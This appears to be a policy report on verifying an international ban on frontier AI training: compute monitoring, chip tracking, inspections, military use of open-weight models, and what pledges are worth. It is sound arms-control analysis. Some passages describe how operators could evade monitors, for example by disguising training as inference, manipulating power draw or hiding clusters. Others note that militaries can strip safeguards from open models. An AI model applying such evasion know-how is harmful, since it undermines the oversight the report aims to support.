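Suppose a large data centre runs 10,000 jobs in a month. Its operator declares 1,000 permitted fine-tuning jobs and says the rest are inference or ordinary computing, but ten of these are really prohibited training. The table assumes Rahman and Tajdari's error rates apply to whole jobs.

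| Type of job | Number | Flagged as training |
|---|---|---|
| Inference and ordinary computing | 8,990 | 275 |
| Permitted fine-tuning | 1,000 | 989 |
| Prohibited training | 10 | 10 |

The classifier raises 1,274 alarms in a month, and fewer than one in a hundred concerns a violation. Most of the alarms correctly detect training, but it is training the treaty allows. If each alarm took a day to resolve, one inspector would need about five years to get through them all.

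Inspectors can greatly reduce this number by comparing the alarms with the operator's declarations. They would set aside the 1,000 declared fine-tuning jobs and check their size separately. That would leave 285 alarms about jobs declared as something other than training, and about one in 29 would be a real violation. Running the same classifier again would help much less, because it would probably misclassify the same jobs again. Inspectors would need a different kind of evidence, such as the results of re-running part of the job. If the operator used the disguises that are hardest to detect, the classifier would catch only four to nine of the ten prohibited jobs.

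Continuous monitoring creates even more alarms. At Kimpson's false-alarm rate, a site with his monitor on each of its 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm, but even a hundredth as many alarms would overwhelm a small team. Inspectors would do better to look for alarms on many connected chips at once, since a large training run should set them off together.

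Combining evidence over time also reduces false alarms. If 1% of five-minute recordings triggered a false alarm, one power meter would produce about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues combined the results of a whole day's recordings before deciding whether to raise an alarm. This produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

### Stronger checks at declared sites

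Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. In principle, states could use any one layer to answer all four of the researchers' questions, so they could combine several in case one fails. The researchers drew on published research and 18 expert interviews to assess readiness.

| Layer | Evidence for inspectors | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip ran | Models, code and data if the security fails | Some versions exist but are probably hackable |
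| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Models, code and data unless secure devices analyse them | Proposed, with technical and security problems |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of declared work | Whether declared work explains all the computing | The work that inspectors re-run | Technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Trade secrets that staff disclose | Ready to set up |
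| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Trade secrets that staff let slip | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and computer intrusion | Potentially anything | Already common practice |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that most methods needed years of research and development. The 2026 experiments provided useful measurements, but only from single chips, servers with up to eight chips, and simulations.

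**Security features in chips.** A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software, which can then record what the chip does. Confidential computing lets several parties encrypt their data so that only a program they have all approved can read it. An inspector could use it to test a company's model without seeing the weights or showing the company the test. AISI has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

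Ansari thinks a narrower use, proving which model produced a given answer, is possible within two or three years. Google and Amazon already offer the underlying technology to cloud customers but do not include it in their main AI services. This proof would confirm that a permitted model had done the declared work, but it would not rule out other work on other chips. Ruling that out would require a secure log on every chip, and owners might have to replace chips that could not keep one.

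A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Taps between chips would show almost everything a large training run does, including the results the chips exchange after each step. The copied data would also include the company's most valuable secrets, so both sides would have to trust the device that analysed it. The most secure taps would require new hardware close to the chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a less intrusive tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would record only hashes, short codes calculated from the data that change if anyone alters it. The operator would keep the data itself. If an inspector later chose an exchange to check, the operator would have to produce data that matched the hash and repeat the computation in a secure facility. Inspectors would see very little of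 the operator's information, but they could be sure that it had not rewritten its records. The tap would not show work that stayed inside the data centre, so inspectors would still need other evidence of how the chips were used.

An inspector can confirm that a training run used the declared data, code and amount of computation by repeating only part of it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training. The inspector picks one interval, starts from the weights saved at its beginning, repeats the declared steps and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar procedure for fine-tuning and inference that divides the work into blocks and re-runs some of them inside secure hardware. The procedure allows for small numerical differences because chips can round the same calculation differently.

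The inspector needs the real weights and data to repeat the work, so both states would have to trust the place where this is done. Baker and colleagues propose using small computing clusters that both sides guard and that release little more than a verdict. Developers could also try to pass a partial check with fake code or data, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an unsolved problem.

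Inspectors need more checks when a violation would take up less of a site's time. At a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29 days, or 8% of a year. If the operator disguised that run as other work, inspectors would need to re-run about 36 random samples of the declared work to have a 95% chance of catching it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes seven hours, or 0.08% of a year, and they would need about 3,700 samples for the same chance. Checking the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at a large site would therefore take about 100 times as many samples as checking a limit of 10²⁶.

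Inspectors could also add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. If little computing time remained unexplained, the operator could not have completed a large hidden run. But 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A 1% error in the accounting would leave enough computation for 12 runs at the MIRI draft's limit, or more than 100 at its cap on further training.

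Power meters can't provide that precision by themselves. The energy needed for one operation depends on the type of numbers, the values being multiplied, and the chip's speed and voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could make declared work use less energy than expected and use the difference for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly. Re-running the declared work under the same conditions made the limit much tighter, because the inspectors then knew how much energy the work should have used.

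Inspectors could avoid much of this monitoring if a site's chips could not work together on a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text for customers, which takes up little space, but not the results that chips exchange during training. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

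A group of 128 H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about 228 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, while a site with 100,000 would need seven hours. Slow connections would also hinder reinforcement learning across several groups, because each group would need the new weights after every update. Sending the weights of Qwen3-235B would take over five hours at an assumed 100 megabits a second. Doing that for each of the 8,000 steps used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero would take nearly five years, though developers might find ways to send much smaller updates. But slow connections would do little to enforce the cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training, because a single group could reach it in about 23 days.

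Scher and Thiergart argue that states can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors who can read the code, watch operators start jobs and question staff do not need to infer everything from power readings. States could begin such inspections now, but companies would have to reveal more of their methods than most technical proposals require. Governments would resist inspections most strongly at military sites.

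### Finding undeclared sites

None of these checks work on chips that inspectors don't know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors can record new chips as they leave the factory and compare past sales with the chips that owners declare.

The records would have to be very accurate. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so inspectors who located 99.9% of them would still miss about 20,000. If one state had all the missing chips and they were as fast as H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. If inspectors missed 1%, the run would take about two weeks. The real danger would be smaller, because some of the missing chips would be broken, lost or scattered among many owners, but inspectors might struggle to tell bad records from deliberate hiding.

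A large secret site would use a noticeable amount of electricity. One study cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* measured a peak of 8.4 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would draw about 105 megawatts before cooling, and satellites could photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. A thousand H100s would draw about one megawatt, a load that a factory or university could easily explain. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft lets people keep undeclared would draw about 17 kilowatts. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers, because a clear picture of a data centre does not show what its chips are doing.

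Training spread over many small sites weakens cluster limits. Besides its memory limit, MIRI's main countermeasure is to move nearly all existing chips into monitored sites as soon as the agreement begins, which would leave few for a secret network. MIRI also expects such a network to need tens of thousands of small sites, each visited by technicians, and considers it impossible to guarantee that no technician would report the network.

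Scher suggests a whistleblower programme modelled on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. States could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues consider these programmes ready to implement but not certain to work, because their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

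If each person on a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others, a project with 1,000 people would almost certainly leak within a year. One with 50 people would have about a 40% chance of leaking in the first year and a 78% chance within three. But the Soviet Union concealed the scale of its much larger biological weapons programme for more than 15 years. In a state that controls travel and punishes families, each person's chance of reporting could be far below 1%, and their decisions may not be independent, because they may all stay silent for the same reasons.

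Intelligence agencies can look for other evidence, such as unusual chip rentals, recruitment of AI researchers or messages between staff. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 let each side check compliance with its own satellites and other technical means, and forbade interference with them. Scher thinks secret AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres leave much physical evidence and research needs relatively few of them. A government that is confident a site exists may also be unwilling to prove it to others by showing how it found out.

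A challenge inspection could help to settle such a dispute. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded one. That makes the provision a weak precedent for how states would behave. A government that demanded an inspection might have to reveal secret sources, and it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. It might also fear a similar demand in return.

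MIRI would let the United States and China, as members of the executive council, demand inspections of suspected sites and carry out random ones. Random visits would make inspections routine, and therefore less insulting, and would help inspectors stay in practice.

Challenge inspections would work much better for enforcing a cluster limit than a run cap. An operator could stop a training job and delete the records before the inspectors arrived, but would find it harder to remove thousands of chips and their cooling and power equipment.

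A suspicious result would not always prove cheating. Baker and colleagues recommend responding in stages, starting with a request for an explanation and moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive monitoring, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties. If states agreed on these steps in advance, inspectors would have options between ignoring an ambiguous alarm and accusing a government of breaking the treaty.

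### Which limits inspectors could check now

A freeze on declared chips is the easiest limit to check. Inspectors can count chips and watch the doors with existing equipment, and factory records can reveal large unexplained purchases. The main uncertainty would be chips that owners had hidden before the first count. Inspectors could also enforce a cluster limit of thousands of chips, particularly if they had the right to visit at short notice, but they could not reliably enforce a limit of 16 H100s. Scher knows of no method that would find all clusters of about eight H100s.

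Inspectors could verify a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on training runs at declared sites if they could read the code and logs. A run of that size would occupy even a very large data centre for weeks, so inspectors would have many chances to notice it. They could start with access to staff and records, then re-run computations and use independent sensors as these methods became reliable.

The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is much harder to check at large sites that mostly do inference, because an operator there could exceed it in a few hours and current methods of accounting for computation are too imprecise to rule that out. States could make the limit more practical by dividing large inference sites into groups of chips with slow connections between them. Otherwise, they would have to accept far more intrusive inspections or a higher limit.

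The cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training is the hardest of the limits to enforce, although it is the most important one for models that people can already download. Inspectors can check the runs that developers declare, but developers could disguise reinforcement learning as ordinary inference or train undetected on a small undeclared cluster. A treaty could still include the cap, because law-abiding companies would follow it and whistleblowers could report companies that don't. But no state should give up anything valuable in exchange for a rival's promise to obey it.

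A pilot at a working data centre would show whether this judgement is too pessimistic. One team would serve customers, run permitted fine-tuning and secretly train a public model with reinforcement learning. Another would try to find the hidden training using power meters, network records and a limited number of re-runs. If the second team consistently found runs of 10²³ FLOP, and raised no more false alarms than a small staff could investigate, negotiators could treat the cap on further training as a real concession. Kimpson and colleagues plan to use an external meter to measure training on many chips, but do not yet have the hardware they need.

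## Military and intelligence use of open-weight models

Armed forces are already adapting public models to run at military sites, where governments would most resist inspections. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence that they had built on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. According to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2024), two of their three institutions belonged to the main research academy of the People's Liberation Army. Meta's licence banned military use, but Meta could not switch off copies that had already been downloaded. Within days of the story, in November 2024, Meta opened Llama to American defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors.

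### Tenders, trials and systems in service

Most of the evidence since then shows what armed forces want to buy or have tried, which is far from proof that a system is in service. The Chinese record is the fullest because the PLA publishes many of its tenders. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period for tools built on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of military purchasing, since the platform that published them posts around 25,000 notices a day. The Taipei Times (2025) noted that Reuters could not verify all of the tenders.

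Other notices are more specific. One from October 2024 was for GLM models from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) on a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a practice network for attack and defence, and wanted the model to support "intelligent attack". Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that two committees of the US House of Representatives collected these notices but did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The chairman of one of them, the House Select Committee on China, has written that DeepSeek is "now integrated" into PLA systems, but the tenders don't prove that.

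Reports of actual use are more modest. A senior aircraft designer who worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. Chinese police mostly use it to draft documents. Cheung and Lau say adoption is at an early stage and quote doubtful military researchers. Some found that the largest DeepSeek model was too big for small drones and that a smaller one sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as overly aggressive target assignments.

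In the United States, the models in confirmed military use are mostly closed. The Pentagon says more than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform, in the first five months. Anthropic's closed Claude models were already running on classified networks through the Maven system. Open-weight models came later. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on secret and more highly classified networks. Two of the eight, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, work on open models, though Reflection had not yet released one, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called open source "a new effort here". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) notes that the announcements gave no dates for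 when any of the models would be available.

Companies are trying to meet the demand. In June, Palantir began offering American agencies a product for running Nvidia's open Nemotron models in their own environments, according to *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026). The offer does not show that any agency had installed the product.

*O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which a French team fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on defence material for a research competition. The adapted models had more knowledge of defence than the original and did at least as well on general tasks. If a small team can do this for a competition, a defence ministry can too, whether or not its country has trained a frontier model.

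### Why these users want the weights

An army that has a model's weights can run it on a network with no outside connection. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered other companies' models unsuitable for classified information. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reports that they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and then trained a Chinese model on the summaries, so that it could work entirely inside military networks. American officers have similar needs. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025), officials and suppliers discuss models small enough for a local computer, perhaps even a laptop. Local models don't need a connection, which a ship or drone may lose when an enemy jams the signal.

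Open-weight models also appeal to militaries because the developer can't refuse a particular use. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and began replacing its models. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called it a mistake to have relied on one model.

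A model can also refuse requests. The Intercept (2026) published contract language in which the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, although both sides say the document was a draft and deny agreeing to that wording. A military using an open-weight model doesn't have to negotiate refusal rates with the developer, because it can remove the safeguards itself. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that anyone can do this to Z.ai's newest public model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

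Open-weight models do not meet every need. The US National Security Agency has reportedly used Anthropic's closed Mythos model despite the government's ban, presumably because no public model was as good at cyber work. The publisher of an open-weight model can also withhold the next version, and the committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. But nobody can take away the version an army already has, so a defence ministry is unlikely to sign a treaty requiring it to stop using that version.

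### What adaptation involves

The simplest method, retrieval, requires no training. Software searches an agency's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the user's question. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the model uses these passages only to write its answer and does not retain them. Retrieval suits secret material because an agency can control who sees which documents and delete them later.

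To fine-tune a model, staff prepare pairs of questions and good answers, and training adjusts the model to produce similar answers. This can teach it military vocabulary or the format of an intelligence report. Engineers then connect the model to maps, databases and email, which can matter more than the choice of model. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox.

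Very little of this would come near the MIRI draft's limits. The table uses six operations per weight for each training token. For Qwen3-235B, it counts only the roughly 22 billion weights that the model uses for each token. The first two fine-tuning examples are assumptions about typical projects, and the last two rows use the estimates given earlier for DeepSeek and Cursor.

| Work | Training FLOP | Under the MIRI draft |
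|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from internal documents | None | No limit applies |
| Fine-tuning Llama 2 13B on 100,000 dialogues of 1,000 tokens | 8 × 10¹⁸ | No approval needed |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3-235B on a billion tokens | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | No approval needed |
| Reinforcement learning like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's | 7 × 10²² | Approval needed |
| Further training like Composer 2's | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 170 times the cap |

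A billion tokens is roughly 750 million words, more than most agencies could label by hand. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed could train on that many tokens in about six hours. An agency would need to train on about 76 billion tokens to reach even the level that requires approval.

Reinforcement learning for cyberattack is the most likely exception. Software on a cyber range can check whether an attack has reached its target, so the range could supply the training tasks and the scores. The PLA's notice does not mention such training, but any service with a range and a public model could try it. A thousand H100s at 20% of full speed would reach the MIRI draft's post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP in about six days.

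### What a training limit would leave in military hands

A ban on frontier training would therefore allow nearly all of this work to continue, which should make it easier for defence ministries to accept. They could keep their models, fine-tune them on secret archives and connect them to new software. The ban also would not duplicate the understanding that the United States and China reached in November 2026 on human involvement in military decisions, which covers how commanders use AI.

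Public models lower the security benefit of an agreement, because military services could keep and adapt them. A government that fears its rival's current cyber units would get no relief. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that, in September, an American developer found Z.ai's newest public model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That developer competes with Z.ai, and Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap in cyber is a little less alarming. On either estimate, the models a military could keep include a capable attack tool.

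States would gain from an agreement because it would end the supply of better base models. The PLA could since have moved the office network in the October 2024 tender to several stronger versions of GLM without training anything itself. If Z.ai had to stop large training runs, later improvements would have to come from adaptation, better software or more inference. US forces rely more on closed models and would stop receiving new ones from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

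A cluster limit would affect armed forces much more than a cap on training runs would. A laptop or a single server would stay below the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, but a classified data centre serving thousands of analysts would probably exceed it. The state would then have to declare the site and let foreign inspectors monitor it, even if nobody there trained a model.

### The case for and against a military exemption

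Defence ministries would probably ask negotiators to exclude military and intelligence sites. They could point to the EU AI Act, which does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. They would also have real secrets to protect, since an enemy could use a list of sites to choose targets in a war, and a rival could use a count of chips to estimate roughly how many intercepted messages an agency could analyse. If most of the work is permitted anyway, inspections would reveal a great deal only to confirm that the work was harmless. The ministries whose consent matters most might also block an agreement without an exemption.

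But a blanket exemption would defeat the purpose of the treaty, because a classified site is the natural place to hide a prohibited run. Ten thousand H100s, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under a year, would draw about 10.5 megawatts before cooling, which could pass for a large base's normal demand. Armed forces also want the necessary chips. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA tenders from 2023 and 2024, and their research centre, CSET, says the evidence shows the PLA seeking advanced American-designed semiconductors.

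Other states also could not easily tell which companies the exemption covered. According to Cheung and Lau, private firms won most of the PLA's DeepSeek contracts, and American forces buy from the same companies that train frontier models. Either government could move a company's training run onto a military site and call it defence work. Inspectors could not count the chips that entered such a site, so errors in the worldwide total would grow every year. Even a state that trained no models on its military sites would struggle to convince its rivals that it was not doing so.

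The EU AI Act's exclusion of military uses is a poor model for an arms control agreement. The Act mainly regulates what companies sell and use in Europe, so it loses little by leaving them out. An arms control agreement exists largely to restrain what governments do for their own security.

A narrower exemption could keep what military models do secret without hiding the chips they run on. Inspectors would have no right to see prompts, documents, fine-tuned weights or results. The state would still have to declare the number of chips at each large site and show that those chips could not work together on a large training run. For small deployments on ships and in vehicles, it could have a fixed allowance of chips in groups of no more than 16. A group of 16 running at 40% of full speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

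The allowance for ordinary chat could be quite small. The War Department reports tens of millions of prompts on GenAI.mil in five months. If a model the size of Qwen3-235B answered 50 million prompts in that time, using 5,000 tokens each, the average load would be slightly less than one H100 could handle at full speed. A hundred chips would be enough even if they ran at a tenth of full speed and peak demand were ten times the average. Agents that work for hours could need hundreds of times as many chips, so the services would ask for far more than 100, and inspectors should not accept their forecasts without evidence.

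### Managed access to classified sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention already has a procedure for inspecting sites that hold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. A state facing a challenge inspection may negotiate "managed access", under which it can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking for banned substances, and ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. If the state keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing prohibited is happening there.

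No real dispute has tested these rules. New START provides better evidence that armed forces will tolerate foreign inspectors. From 2011 until the pandemic stopped visits in 2020, American and Russian inspectors regularly entered each other's nuclear bases. They counted the warheads on selected missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. Both sides wanted the count badly enough to allow these visits, and each had similar bases to show in return.

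At a classified data centre, staff could turn off the screens and cover the labels while inspectors counted chips and traced cables. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the chips in small groups with only slow links between them, which inspectors could confirm without reading any code. A sensor on the power supply could monitor for signs of a large training run. Its readings might also reveal when analysts were unusually busy, perhaps just before an attack, so the sensor would have to report only whether it had found such signs, and only after a delay.

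Remote checks would be of little use. A chip on an isolated network can't respond to the timing signals that would otherwise confirm its location, and a military or intelligence service would be unlikely to connect a secret network to the outside for that purpose. Inspectors would have to visit often in person. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours between inspectors' arrival in the country and entry to the site. In that time, an operator with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 70 hours, but could not easily remove and hide the chips.

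Managed access is a reasonable way to check chip counts and connections at military sites, and it would make it hard to use those sites for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It would not stop six days of reinforcement learning on a cyber range between visits. Negotiators should assume that capable military and intelligence services will do such training whatever the treaty says, and should make no concessions in return for a promise not to.

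## What a pledge is worth from a state with no frontier programme

Most governments could sign a ban on frontier training without cancelling anything, because nobody in their countries trains frontier models. Scher and colleagues want their coalition to include as many countries as possible, so it would receive many such pledges. Negotiators need to know which of them are worth offering something in return for.

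A promise has additionality if it changes what would otherwise have happened. The term is common in carbon offsetting, where a company might pay a landowner not to cut down a forest. If the landowner never intended to cut it down, the company has paid for nothing. Similarly, a state that could not have trained a frontier model does not delay frontier development by promising not to train one.

### Three states offer to sign

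Suppose the states that train frontier models have agreed to stop for ten years, and three others offer to join for $1 billion each.

An island state with no large data centres and few AI researchers would not train a frontier model in the next ten years, whether or not it signed the agreement. If the coalition paid it to sign, the payment would not delay the development of any frontier model.

An industrial state has good universities and is building a national computing centre. Without an agreement, it has a 20% chance of starting a frontier programme in about five years. If signing cuts that chance to 5%, the coalition benefits only in the second half of the agreement. It should not pay the full amount at the start, because the state could take the money, comply during the years when it couldn't start a programme anyway, and leave in year six.

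A state with no AI developers might still host a data centre with 100,000 H100s. If a foreign company outside the agreement had 10,000 H100s at home, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 292 days on its own chips and 29 days on the host's. By refusing to rent out its chips, the host would delay the run by nearly nine months. But if a neighbouring country offered the company a similar data centre, the company could rent that instead, and the refusal would not delay the run. A host's pledge is therefore worth much more if all the other likely hosts sign too.

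Paying for empty promises can also do harm. If the island state got $1 billion for its pledge, other governments would have reason to announce frontier programmes they had never intended to build. A long list of signatories could also make the halt look stronger than it was.

Whether a pledge makes a state give anything up depends on the limit as well as the state. Few countries could manage a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but many could afford to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. Switzerland has no frontier programme, yet in 2025 its public universities released Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A Swiss promise to obey the MIRI limit would therefore rule out training runs of a size that Switzerland has already carried out.

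### Refusing to host another country's training

Renting chips abroad lets a developer train in a country where it has no staff. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a senior technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of doing this. He said the company had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He spoke days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, but he did not say in the quoted remark that K3 was trained in Thailand. Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen report in *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable* that the Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded". Moonshot has not responded to the allegation, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

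Other reports suggest that Moonshot had plenty of chips elsewhere. *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs* (Asianet Newsable) relays a Bloomberg story that the Kimi models, including K3, rely on about 20,000 Nvidia chips leased from Alibaba. Alibaba denied supplying the H200 chips that Bloomberg's sources described, but did not deny supplying 20,000 processors. One source also said Moonshot could get newer Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia, though it was unclear whether it rented them legally or bought them without permission. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes another Bloomberg report, of a deal for 32 servers in China containing banned chips. Moonshot disputes that report.

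If these reports are right, a Thai refusal might have slowed Moonshot without stopping it. Suppose the 20,000 chips were as fast as H100s and Moonshot could add the equivalent of 5,000 more in Thailand, an invented figure. At 40% of full speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 146 days on the Chinese chips alone and 117 days on both groups together, so Thailand's refusal would delay the run by about a month. The refusal would matter much more if China had joined the agreement and inspectors were watching Alibaba's chips, because a company looking for somewhere to train secretly would have fewer alternatives.

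Southeast Asia and the Gulf could host a lot of training. Thailand has 35 data centres in operation and 117 more awaiting investment approval, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand freezes 49 data centres as resource fears escalate* (2026). In the first half of 2026, the Thai government approved AI and data-centre projects worth 886 billion baht, or about $27 billion. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. If fully built, it could power about 4.8 million H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling. That is over four times the number of frontier chips Epoch AI attributes to China.

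Some of these countries would lose significant business by refusing to host. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of capacity in Southeast Asia's data-centre boom at 32% to 63%. That range is too wide to calculate fair compensation. The loss should be smaller than the figures suggest, since Chinese customers could still rent the chips for inference and other permitted work.

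A hosting duty should also make clear which state is responsible for a training run. The MIRI draft bars a party from letting "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed the training limits. In a case like the one Kratsios alleges, the engineers might be in Beijing, the chips in Thailand, and the data centre's owner in a third country. Each government could say another was responsible. A clearer rule would cover every training run on chips in a state's territory, whoever ordered it, and require data-centre operators to identify their customers.

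A host also needs the legal power to keep its promise. In September 2026 Thailand tried to pause work on 49 data centres while it wrote new regulations. Tom's Hardware's *Thailand asks data center operators to suspend 49 buildouts* quotes Danucha Pichayanan, head of the state planning agency, as saying "we don't have the power to suspend the construction". Companies could also get data centres permitted as warehouses. Tom's Hardware expected the new regulations to cover electricity and water, which would not show officials what the chips were computing. Malaysia may get closer to monitoring the chips. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

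### Policing chips and isolating hold-outs

Some states with no frontier programme have more influence over AI development than most states that train models. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. If the Taiwanese or Dutch government admitted inspectors and stopped sales to states that refused to join the agreement, it would greatly restrict what those states could build.

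Countries that chips pass through also matter. Under the MIRI draft, a party would have to give 14 days' notice before any AI chips moved, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body's approval. Inspectors could watch the transfer. The technical body would normally approve sales between parties and refuse sales to anyone else. Parties would also have to update their registers of large clusters every 90 days, including serial numbers where available.

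Suppose a distributor in a small trading country imports 8,000 H100s, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a year, and secretly sells them to a state outside the agreement. The trading country could never have trained such a model itself, but its customs officers could have prevented the sale. If it had signed the agreement, inspectors could also have asked to see the chips and found them missing.

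Inspections are useful even in countries that seem unlikely to cheat. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any large cluster within 12 hours. Each country that accepts this rule leaves others fewer places to hide chips.

Scher and colleagues propose a bargain much like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Parties could own AI chips and run existing models under supervision, while states that refused to sign would have trouble buying chips. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member states, though Scher and colleagues say the coalition could ban that too. A small state would pay little to join, because only members of the executive council would fund the regular budget, but it would have little say in the council's decisions.

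### What nuclear pledges changed

The 1971 Seabed Treaty is an example of a promise that changed little. Its members agreed not to place nuclear weapons on the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. No government was known to be preparing to do so, and submarines, which the treaty did not restrict, could carry missiles from place to place. States have kept the promise, but they would almost certainly have behaved the same way without it. At best, the treaty ruled out an option that might have become attractive later, with almost no sacrifice by anyone.

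Political scientists have long warned against treating this kind of compliance as success. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway.

The NPT is harder to judge. Its 191 parties include many countries that could never have built a bomb, while India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without joining. North Korea joined and later left. The low number of nuclear states could therefore mean the treaty restrained its members, or that most governments that wanted weapons stayed out.

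Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these explanations in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Their statistical model allowed for unobserved reasons that might make a government more willing to join the treaty and less interested in nuclear weapons. They still found that members were less likely to pursue such weapons. The result is encouraging, but it depends on how well the model accounts for intentions that governments kept secret.

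Research on another treaty commitment shows how much this correction can matter. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) examined states that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain currency payments. It found that most of the promise's apparent effect came from differences between these states and those that had not made it. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins used a different method the same year and concluded that the promise did constrain states.

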